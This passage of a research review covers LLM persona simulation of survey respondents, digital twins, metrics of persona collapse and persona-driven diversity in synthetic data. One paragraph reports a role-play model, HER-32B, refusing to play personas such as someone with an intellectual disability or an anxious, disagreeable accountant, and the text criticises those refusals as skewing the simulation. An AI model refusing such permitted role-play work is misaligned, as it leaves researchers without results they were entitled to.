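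Suppose respondent $i$ has traits $t_{i1}, \dots, t_{ik}$, such as being over 65 and having no degree. The score for giving that respondent story $j$ is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator has each of those traits:

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

If a narrator is 70% likely to be over 65 and 90% likely to have no degree, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. One version of the method finds the one-to-one pairing of stories and respondents with the highest total score. A "greedy" version gives each respondent the highest-scoring story, even if someone else already has it. The researchers then add the respondent's actual demographics to the story and ask the survey questions in order, keeping earlier answers in the prompt so they can influence later ones.

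Moon and colleagues tried this on three Pew surveys, using six to eight questions from each. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers for greedy matching and for the better of two label prompts. It also includes a later test by Yu and colleagues on the same surveys.

| Model and prompt | Medicine and food | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, best label | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
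| Llama-3-70B, backstories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, best label | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, backstories | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best label (Yu and colleagues) | 0.235 | 0.346 | 0.180 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, backstories (Yu and colleagues) | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.139 |
| One random half of the humans against the other | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The last row is a realistic target, because even two halves of the same human sample differ a little. With Llama-3-70B, backstories closed only 4% to 14% of the gap between the best label and that target. With Mixtral, a plain biography beat the backstories in two of the three surveys.

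Yu and colleagues got much better results, closing between 41% and 50% of the distance. They used a larger pool of stories and a different model, so it isn't clear what caused the improvement. Both teams are at Berkeley and share two members, so a replication by another group would be valuable. Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between captions in 49 *New Yorker* cartoon contests. The majority vote of the personas matched the human favourite 51% of the time with short demographic descriptions and 59% with backstories. With so few contests, that difference could easily be chance, but the average share of votes for the human favourite also rose, from 52% to 60%, which is stronger evidence.

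Matching matters a great deal. When Moon and colleagues assigned the stories at random on the medicine and food survey, Llama-3-70B's distance rose from 0.227 to 0.270, worse than with either label prompt. A life story from the wrong sort of person can therefore be worse than no story. Moon and colleagues report that good matching brought an improvement of 18% on this measure, and 27% on a measure of how well the correlations between answers match human ones. They give the same two percentages in the paper's summary as the method's best improvements, so these figures shouldn't be read as the usual gain over a label.

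### More stories, longer stories, fewer contradictions

Kang and colleagues extended the method by replacing the single request for a life story with a simulated interview. The base model answers a series of open questions about its narrator's life, with all the earlier answers in view. The interviews average about 2,500 tokens, roughly five times the length of an Anthology story. At that length, base models tend to produce contradictions or drift off topic. A narrator born in California may later claim to have always lived in another state, or the interview may turn into computer code. A second model therefore checks every answer and rejects those with contradictions or unrelated text. Automating this check let the team collect about 40,000 stories.

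Kang and colleagues tested the stories on surveys about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, to find out whether a model would answer like a real member of the group or like an outsider's idea of one. An outsider can often guess what a typical Republican thinks about taxes, but may have a poorer idea of what Republicans think about Democrats, or of what they think Democrats think of them.

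In one Pew survey, members of each party rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points higher than Republicans rated it. Mistral-Small produced a gap of 0.05 with a list of demographic questions and answers, 1.00 with Anthology stories and 1.02 with the longer interviews. With Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were 0.23, 0.38 and 0.76. Most of Mistral-Small's gain came from having a life story at all, while Llama gained more from the added length. In two Qwen models, the longer interviews produced gaps slightly further from the human gap for Democrats than the Anthology stories did.

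Kang and colleagues also separated the effects of number, length and consistency, using Mistral-Small and a study of what partisans believe the other side thinks of them:

- Increasing the collection from 2,500 stories to 41,000 brought the answers closer to the human ones, mainly for Democrats. A larger collection makes it easier to find a good match for each respondent.
- Raising the number of interview questions from one to ten, which took the average story from 598 words to 2,107, also helped.
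- Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

The last result suggests that some of the apparent benefit of length depends on quality control, because a longer story has more chances to contradict itself. All three results come from one study of one model, so their exact sizes are tentative.

For comparison, the team tried a method from Park and colleagues' project in which GPT-4o first writes expert reflections on a person, as a psychologist might, and then reasons its way to an answer. This gave a gap of 1.26 for Democrats, against 1.63 for humans. Every base model was further from the human figure, though Mixtral with the longer backstories was only slightly further. But the simulated people were far too alike. The effect size, which is the gap divided by the spread of the answers, was 3.6 against 2.2 for humans, which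 implies that the answers had less than half the human spread.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, tested the longer backstories on decisions about money instead of opinions. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another, and people tend to give more to supporters of their own party. In one human study, this favouritism was 0.66 for Democrats and 0.65 for Republicans. Qwen-2.5-72B gave 1.66 and 0.26 with a list of demographic answers, and 0.72 and 0.73 with backstories, which is close to the human results. Backstories were not always more accurate, however. In a trust game, where the second player can return some of the money, Democrats' favouritism was 2.11 among humans. Mistral-Small gave 2.20 with a one-paragraph biography and 1.49 with a backstory.

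### Interviews with real people

Generated backstories are fictional, apart from the demographics that researchers attach to them. Park and colleagues instead collected life stories from the people they wanted to simulate. An AI interviewed each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, using the American Voices Project questions that Kang and colleagues also drew on for their invented interviews. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, to show how consistent their responses were.

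For each participant, Claude Opus 5.5 received one kind of information and predicted the person's answers. When that information was the person's survey answers, the team removed the questions the model was about to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that too closely resembled something in the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
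| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most popular answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Such results are often presented as a percentage of the last row. The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for simulations that were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that demographics alone scored about 70% on that scale. In the newer results, the interview scores 87% and demographics 76%, while always guessing the most popular answer, which requires no simulation, scores 75%.

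A more informative measure is how far each method gets from the accuracy of always guessing the most popular answer towards the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. Demographics cover about 5% of that distance, the interview 50%, and the interview and survey answers together 67%. This large gain is the clearest benefit of real detail in this literature.

The model seems to use the facts in an interview more than the way the person talks. When the team replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work, even if the student never says so.

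A two-hour interview may also be longer than necessary. With a random 80% of the transcript removed, accuracy was still 67.1%, which preserves about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, however, because random excerpts from a long conversation still touch on many subjects.

Richer information also improved predictions of personality, raising the correlation between predicted and actual traits from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys combined, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. The added detail made the simulated sample as a whole more realistic too. The standard deviation of its answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human figure, and the median factor by which it exaggerated the effects of the five experiments fell from 8.2 to 4.9, which is still far too high for anyone planning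 a real experiment.

In the economic games, the extra detail did not make predictions more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given 0.28. The richer simulations were also worse at telling generous people from selfish ones, with correlations to people's real choices between 0.45 and 0.50, compared with 0.56 for demographics. Park and colleagues attribute this to the simulated players tending to choose whatever earns the most money, and suggest that interviews capture people's professed values better than what they do when money is at stake.

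Three members of the team, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the analysis afterwards.

### How a twin can be accurate and still miss the person

A larger set of tests produced much less favorable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited back people from Toubia and colleagues' dataset for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. Topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. GPT-4.1 acted as each participant's digital twin, answering the same questions with that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions in its prompt.

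| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's default) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but hundreds of personal answers made them barely more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The personal answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is weak, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance between people.

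The two measures come apart because they reward different things. Accuracy here is not the share of exact matches. If a person answers $h$ and the twin answers $t$,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|h - t|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

averaged over people. Correlation ignores how close the numbers are and measures whether the people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers. Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and we build two invented sets of twins:

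| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Cautious twins | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Shifted twins | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 | 1 |

The cautious twins' answers stay near the middle, so they are never far wrong, but they don't show who agrees more than whom. The shifted twins rank everyone correctly but overstate every answer by two points. Answers near the middle tend to score well on accuracy. A twin that always answered 4 would score 0.71 even if people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7.

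The right measure depends on the task. A company that wants to know which customers will like a product needs predictions that correlate with their answers, while one that wants the average rating needs an accurate mean. The twins weren't especially good at estimating averages either. Their average answers differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

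Some of the weakness may come from the information rather than the model, because answers to the 500 questions may be poor predictors of how somebody will react to a hiring algorithm. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same records, along with other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. It needed about 180 of those answers to match the twins' correlation, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29.

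Peng and colleagues went on to look for patterns in the twins' errors and described five:

- **Insufficient individuation:** a twin's answers resemble the model's default more than they resemble the person's.
- **Stereotyping:** the answers lean towards what the person's demographics would predict.
- **Representation bias:** twins are more accurate for some groups than others, such as people with more education and higher incomes.
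- **Ideological bias:** the answers are less faithful to some political views than to others.
- **Hyper-rationality:** twins reason better and know more than the people they represent.

The journal version, *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, reports that the team did not preregister this part of the work, so it is best read as a list of things to check in other simulations.

When Park and colleagues gave their simulations only demographics, the simulations agreed with the model's default answers 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the default answers 64% of the time and with the person 73%, but the added detail did not reduce their hyper-rationality.

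### Why the two projects disagree

Added detail helped a lot in Park and colleagues' study but very little in Peng and colleagues'. The two studies used different models, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini and got their best results from GPT-4.1. The studies also scored answers differently, and exact matches on survey questions leave more room for improvement than a measure on which random answers already get 0.63.

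The most important difference seems to be how relevant the detail was to the questions. The interviews covered family, work, religion and politics, which are also topics in the General Social Survey. The survey answers given to the model came from the same questionnaire as the answers it had to predict. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new topics, and their records consisted largely of personality scales and reasoning tests. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Survey answers worked best for predicting attitudes, interviews worked best for background, work and religion, and neither helped with the economic games. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth the expense if the task were about exercise.

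Neither project tested the effect of relevance directly, which would require giving the same model equally long records that differ in how closely they relate to the question. Until someone runs that test, "more detail" is a poor explanation for the successful cases.

### Who wrote the details

A model can produce as much detail as anyone wants for almost nothing, so it is tempting to let it fill in the persona. In theory, this should achieve little. Suppose a model expands a demographic label $P$ into a life story $D$, and then answers a question $q$ with both in its prompt. If the model is consistent and writes the story without seeing the question, then averaging over all the stories it might write gives

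$$\sum_D p(y \mid q, P, D)\, p(D \mid P) = p(y \mid q, P)$$

which is the distribution it would have produced from the label alone. The model made up the story from what it already associated with the label, so the story contains no new information about any real person.

Generated stories can still be useful, because real models aren't consistent in this way. A story may bring out what a model has learned about a group better than a label does, especially in a base model. It can also make one simulated person's answers more consistent with each other. A narrator who resents doctors in the story may distrust them in both question 3 and question 8, whereas with only a label the model might draw a new attitude each time. A story could therefore improve the relations between answers even if the survey totals stayed the same.

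The same inconsistency can also do harm, because any slant in the stories passes into the answers. Ang Li and colleagues found this in *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch* (2025). According to a summary by Taday Morocho and colleagues, simulated populations in US election forecasts and opinion surveys drifted further from reality as models generated more of the personas' attributes. The personas also contained few references to hardship or social difficulties. If a model gives every persona a loving family and a satisfying job, a survey of them will miss the opinions people form when they have neither.

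Moon and colleagues (2026) accept these findings but argue that the bias comes from post-training and that base models don't share it. As evidence of what post-training does, they compare models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on human Reddit posts. Perplexity is typically 50% to 100% higher for post-trained models than for their base models. This is further evidence that post-trained models predict human writing less well, but it doesn't show that a base model's life stories are free of slant. Those stories could still be slanted because people who write about themselves online are not a random sample of the population.

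Even with base models, the best method is not settled. Moon and colleagues' original experiment included stories that a model wrote to fit a given respondent's demographics. In all three surveys, these did worse than freely written stories with greedy matching when the model was Llama-3-70B, but better when it was Mixtral.

True details don't guarantee an improvement either. Participants in Park and colleagues' study wrote short paragraphs about their background and personality, and these gave 59.7% accuracy, slightly lower than demographics did. People introducing themselves in a few sentences may leave out what would help predict their views on, say, the courts or the press.

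*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that adding attributes can even make personas harder to tell apart. A researcher who lengthens a persona should therefore compare it with the shorter version, and with a prompt that has no persona, on the same questions. Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend routinely reporting the comparison with no persona, broken down by question and by group, because the average can stay the same when errors only move from one group to another.

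## Loss of variety across simulated people and generated text

A simulated population can include every age, faith and occupation and still give answers that are too similar. Social scientists found this in some of the earliest surveys they gave to chatbots. Developers who use personas to vary training data face the same risk, often without a human population to compare against.

### Early signs in survey answers

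In 2023, a team of political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 people who had taken part in a long-running US election survey in 2016 or 2020. Each prompt included the person's age, race, education, income and politics. The model rated groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). It did this 30 times for each person.

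Each average simulated rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, though that is a loose test when people disagree so much about the groups being rated. The simulated ratings often varied much less than the human ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

A researcher who planned a real survey from such data could badly misjudge its size. Suppose the aim is to detect whether partisans' preference for their own party has changed since 2012. If the average change is $\delta$ points and individual answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a 99% chance of detecting it takes roughly

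$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 2.33)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

respondents. In the human data the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation 31.4, which calls for about 300 people. ChatGPT's answers gave 12.5 and 16.1, which calls for about 30. The exaggerated change and the shrunken spread both make the survey look easier than it is.

The team also ran regressions, which estimate how a rating varies with one trait, such as income, when the other traits stay the same. Of the estimates based on ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So in about 15% of all estimates, a trait associated with warmer feelings among real people was associated with colder feelings among simulated ones, or the reverse.

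When the researchers repeated a simpler prompt that July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings were higher and the warmest slightly lower. The spread of a commercial model's answers can therefore shift from one month to the next even when researchers change nothing.

*Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) noted that most researchers studied the average of the simulated answers and few paid attention to their variance. An exception was Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* that models showed low variance and a strong bias on every topic.

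Boelaert and colleagues found that a model's answers covered only a small part of the range of human positions. Unusually, that part varied randomly from one question to the next, which they called "machine bias". Earlier critics had mostly worried about social bias, where a model consistently answers like one sort of person, such as a young graduate. A pollster could partly correct for social bias by giving those answers less weight. If Boelaert and colleagues are right, knowing how to correct answers about taxes is little help in correcting answers about immigration.

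### Measuring the shape of a crowd

Variance is calculated one question at a time, so it may not show how similar people are across all their answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated each person's answers to an entire questionnaire as a point in space. A 44-item questionnaire gives a 44-dimensional space, and a population is a cloud of points in it. They measured three properties of the cloud to gauge persona collapse.

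The first, coverage, is the share of the human cloud that the simulated one reaches. Around each real person $x_j$, draw a sphere that extends to that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour, at distance $r_k(x_j)$. Coverage is the fraction of the $N_h$ spheres that contain at least one simulated person:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{distance from } x_j \text{ to the nearest simulated person} \le r_k(x_j)\right]$$

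A simulated population could reach most of the spheres and still consist mainly of a few dense clumps. To measure uniformity, Xiao and colleagues used the Hopkins statistic, which ecologists devised for studying how plants are scattered over a field. Pick some random locations and add up their distances to the nearest simulated person, $U$. Then pick the same number of simulated people and add up their distances to their own nearest neighbours, $W$. The statistic is

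$$H = \frac{U}{U + W}$$

If people are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and $H$ is near 0.5. If they are clumped, they are close to each other but most random locations are far from anyone, so $H$ approaches 1.

Complexity is the number of independent ways in which people differ. On a line, doubling the distance you look in each direction doubles the number of neighbours you find. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^m$. The measure, called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), works backwards from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to a person's $k$ nearest neighbours:

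$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The team also measured how many answer options a population effectively uses. If a share $p_c$ chooses option $c$, this number is $E = 1/\sum_c p_c^2$. It is 1 if everyone chooses the same option and 5 if the population splits evenly over a five-point scale.

### What the crowd looked like

Xiao and colleagues built their personas by sampling values for 26 attributes, including age, country, religion, hobbies, criminal record and level of each Big Five personality trait. They discarded 856 of 2,000 combinations, mostly for contradictions such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept 1,144. Eight models played every persona in three tasks: a 44-item personality questionnaire, 131 moral dilemmas, and a self-introduction that each persona wrote three times. The human reference for the questionnaire was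 the 2,058 Americans in Toubia and colleagues' dataset.

The table shows the personality results. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on that trait. The last column is the gap between high-trait and low-trait personas, divided by the spread within each group. The last four models had extra training for role-play.

| Population | Coverage | Dimensions (LID) | Options used ($E$) | Clumping ($H$) | Fidelity | High–low gap ($d$) |
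|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | 0.57 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
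| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight simulated populations were more clumped than the human one and varied along about half as many dimensions or fewer. Qwen3-4B covered 80% of the human neighbourhoods but varied along only 7.3 dimensions, compared with 14.4 for humans. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, varied along more dimensions than humans and showed no clumping, but it covered only 6% of the human neighbourhoods and had by far the lowest fidelity. Answers picked nearly at random would produce similar figures, so its variety probably has little to do with the personas.

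The team tested whether adding more personas helps by drawing samples of between 50 and 1,100. Coverage, which can only rise as a population grows, rose slowly, and the clumping got worse. They conclude that huge collections will not fix the problem, and name as an example *MatrAIx* (2026), which offers 8.3 billion persona records with up to 1,290 attributes each. That conclusion extrapolates a long way from 1,100 personas, but the burden of proof is now on the builders of such collections. *MatrAIx* reports that its agents showed or held back an assigned behaviour correctly in 91.5% of 400 controlled trials, but this result concerns individual agents, and a population could score well on it while being far too uniform.

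Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the least varied personality results, giving the neutral answer to 83.7% of the items, but the most varied answers on the moral dilemmas, where it used 4.27 of the five options on average. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but the narrowest answers on the moral dilemmas, where it effectively used 1.20 options. All 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

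It is hard to say how much of CoSER-Llama-8B's moral variety is real, since there were no human answers to compare it with and random answers would also score well. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral judgements. A low figure isn't necessarily a flaw. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 finding by Hu and Collier that such attributes usually explain less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements across a range of language tasks. But 0.5% is still very little for dilemmas on which one might expect liberals and conservatives to differ.

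### Obedient personas, exaggerated people

The models that followed their personas most faithfully also separated high-trait from low-trait personas the most. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of $d$ > 6 between the two groups, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of $d$ = 13.7. The largest possible gap on a five-point scale is 4 points, so the spread within each group for Qwen3-32B was at most 4 / 13.7 ≈ 0.3 points, and nearly all personas with "high extraversion" in the prompt were extraverted to the same degree.

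Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with differences between human groups, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 in personality research. That comparison makes the models' gaps look more excessive than they are, because those human groups are defined by something other than the trait being measured, whereas the prompt stated the trait that the questionnaire measured. A fairer test is to compare people who score in the top third on a trait with those in the bottom third. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gap is about 4.1. By that standard, the gaps for Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are about right, and those for the five most faithful models are too large by a factor of roughly two to three.

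The three-level labels may also account for some of the clumping. A model that interprets "high", "neutral" and "low" literally will produce only three levels of extraversion, while real people fall anywhere along the scale. Backstories or actual questionnaire answers might reduce the clumping, but the experiment didn't include them.

Training a model specifically for role-play reduced coverage in both cases the team could follow. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when Llama-3.1-8B was trained further on characters from literature to make CoSER-Llama-8B. The other case began with Qwen3-32B, which had coverage of 0.64. The researchers trained CoSER-Qwen-32B to imitate role-play examples, as an approximation of the middle stage of HER-32B's training, and its coverage was 0.56. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good performances, lowered coverage further to 0.38 in HER-32B. This last stage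 widened the range of answers to 3.58 options, compared with 3.69 for humans, but many of the new combinations of answers were unlike those of any real respondent.

Developers of role-play models mostly want vivid, recognisable characters, so role-play training may well reward exaggeration, such as making a ship's captain extremely conscientious rather than slightly more so than average. Two training pipelines are too few to show that it always does.

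### Who goes missing

In the free-form self-introductions, the models mentioned some persona attributes far more often than others. Averaged over the eight models, 89% of the texts mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 57% mentioned politics, 30% age and 23% social class. Xiao and colleagues counted keywords, so they would have missed texts that conveyed class by describing a job or a neighbourhood. They also had no human introductions for comparison, and real people seldom state their social class to a stranger either.

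Many of the texts followed a template. Llama-3.1-8B tended to follow the same eleven steps in order, from a greeting and basic facts to a philosophical reflection and a closing statement of identity. One in five of CoSER-Llama-8B's introductions opened with the same sentence, apart from names and numbers. By contrast, the three introductions MiniMax-M2-Her wrote for each persona differed in style almost as much as introductions for different personas, so only 17% of the stylistic variation came from the personas.

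A few personas were missing from the simulation because HER-32B refused to play them. It sometimes declined to write as someone with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. It also refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, because such emotional volatility might not suit a stable career in accounting. The missing education is a fair objection, but many accountants are anxious and disagreeable, and a simulation that leaves them out makes the profession look more uniform than it is. The paper doesn't report how many personas were refused, so we can't tell how much the refusals affected the results.

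The study has some larger gaps. Most of the models were open ones with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest model exaggerated traits the most, so increasing size alone may not fix the problem. The human reference was American, while the personas came from several countries. Xiao and colleagues argue that a global reference would have made the models look worse, because there would have been more variety to cover. That is plausible, although some of the simulated people who fell outside the American range might have resembled real people elsewhere. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether the collapse comes from post-training.

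### Personas as a source of varied text

Developers who want varied training data have a simpler goal than pollsters, since the output only has to avoid repetition and doesn't have to match any population.

The best-known resource for this is PersonaHub, which Tao Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab released in 2024. They derived a billion short persona descriptions from web text. As *Polypersona* (2025) summarises the idea, each persona carries some of the world's information, so different personas should draw on different parts of what the model has learned. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that the public release contains 200,000 personas and lists two newer public collections of about a million each.

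Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether such personas produce the promised variety. They first compared instructions that a model wrote on behalf of PersonaHub personas with two collections of human-written instructions. One measure was the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a text becomes when a program like zip removes its repetitions, so a higher ratio means more repetition. The human collections scored 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona-based ones 2.84 and 3.20. The persona-based instructions were also more repetitive on the four other measures.

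They then had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, answer 100 creative-writing prompts in three ways: with no persona, with a detailed PersonaHub persona, and with a shortened version of that persona. For example, they cut "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" to "a PR manager".

| Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
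|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, with a word limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Detailed persona, with a word limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |
| Human answers | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Personas made the wording slightly more varied, and extra detail in the personas made almost no difference. For Llama, asking for an answer no longer than the human one increased this variety more than three times as much as adding a persona did. A measure of similarity in meaning hardly changed in either model.

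The experiment probably understates how much variety personas can add, because each score covered answers to 100 different prompts, which would differ from each other even without personas. People use PersonaHub to get different replies to the same request, so a closer test would compare 100 answers to a single prompt, with and without personas.

Measures of wording can also mislead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared several versions of one model on creative writing. Between the base model and one of the finished assistants, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The assistant used a richer vocabulary to tell much the same story, so a developer who tracked only the wording would have thought that variety had improved.

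In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues averaged a model's activations over its responses for each persona and measured the distances between these averages. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance was 14.38 when personas consisted only of an age and a gender, and below 6 for the most detailed personas. PersonaHub's personas were also much closer together than the age-and-gender ones. These results suggest a loss of variety, but distances between activations are hard to interpret, and personas with similar activations could still produce quite different texts.

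### Two cases where personas changed more

da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, found that the effect of a persona depended on what the model was writing. Two small models that can process images looked at 50 city scenes under 24 persona profiles, which combined gender, income, politics and personality. Each profile saw every image 50 times. For each image the model wrote a caption, chose tags from a list, rated the scene from negative to positive, and justified the rating.

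To measure how much the profiles mattered, the researchers calculated $(\mu_D - \mu_O)/\mu_D$, where $\mu_D$ is the average similarity of texts from the same profile and $\mu_O$ is the average similarity of texts from different profiles. If the persona has no effect, this is zero.

| | Qwen3-VL | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Tags | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Justifications | 14.9% | 30.0% |

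The simulated people perceived the same scene but disagreed about how to interpret it. Income had the largest effect on their justifications in both models, and gender had the smallest.

The contrast comes partly from the prompt, which instructed the model to write the caption independently of the persona and the justification in the persona's voice. The captions therefore reflect that instruction as much as anything else. A justification may also repeat a word from the persona, such as "low-income", which would make texts from one profile look alike. Without human viewers for comparison, we can't tell whether real rich and poor people would differ in these ways.

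The clearest gain in variety comes from a small study of a simulated concert audience. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten simulated fans comment in a live chat while a human participant watched a performance by the group LOONA. Every eight seconds, each fan could post a message or stay silent. In one condition, each fan had a detailed persona with its own style of chatting, and seven also had a favourite singer. In the other condition, each had only the general instructions and a first name.

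Without personas, all ten simulated fans posted about 32 messages per session, which was nearly the maximum. In one session they all wrote "orbits assemble" at once ("Orbits" are LOONA's fans), copying an example from their instructions. With personas, they repeated themselves less and differed in message length, emojis and capital letters. The gap between the most and least talkative fan rose from 1 message to 23. Personas increased variety even though the researchers had raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 in the condition without them, because at 0.7 its fans copied each other and the examples even more.

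Some instructions worked much better than others. A fan who usually lurked but couldn't hold back when her favourite singer appeared posted an average of 9 messages. A newcomer posted an average of 31, even though the persona included an instruction to type rarely.

The eleven human participants rated the chat with personas more natural, at 5.5 out of 7 against 4.0, but felt no more connected or engaged. Eight said they couldn't clearly distinguish individuals in the audience. People evidently don't always notice measurable variety, though K-pop fans may not pay much attention to individuals in a real chat either.

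### Why personas add variety in some tasks

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate the variety within each persona from the variety between them. For a collection of texts $Y$ written under personas $P$,

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid P) + I(Y; P)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the texts from a single persona. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the persona affects the text.

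Suppose a model without a persona writes one of four maths problems, each equally often, so its output has an entropy of 2 bits. If it is instead given 16 personas, used equally often, and each always leads to a different problem, then each persona's output has no variety but the combined output has an entropy of 4 bits. Several personas may lead to the same problem, as when shopkeepers and market traders all get the one about counting change. If the 16 personas are split evenly among only four problems, the combined entropy is 2 bits, the same as without personas.

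This explains how personas can be useful for training data even when each one gives very predictable answers. It also suggests that they will help more when the prompts are similar and leave much of the answer open. The concert chat had a lot of room for improvement because ten copies of a model were answering the same question with nearly identical prompts. The writing prompts in Kambhatla and colleagues' experiment already differed from one another. The team also found that detailed and short personas produced more similar answers as prompts got longer, and concluded that a detailed request overrides the persona. Captions are an extreme case because the picture largely determines what to write.

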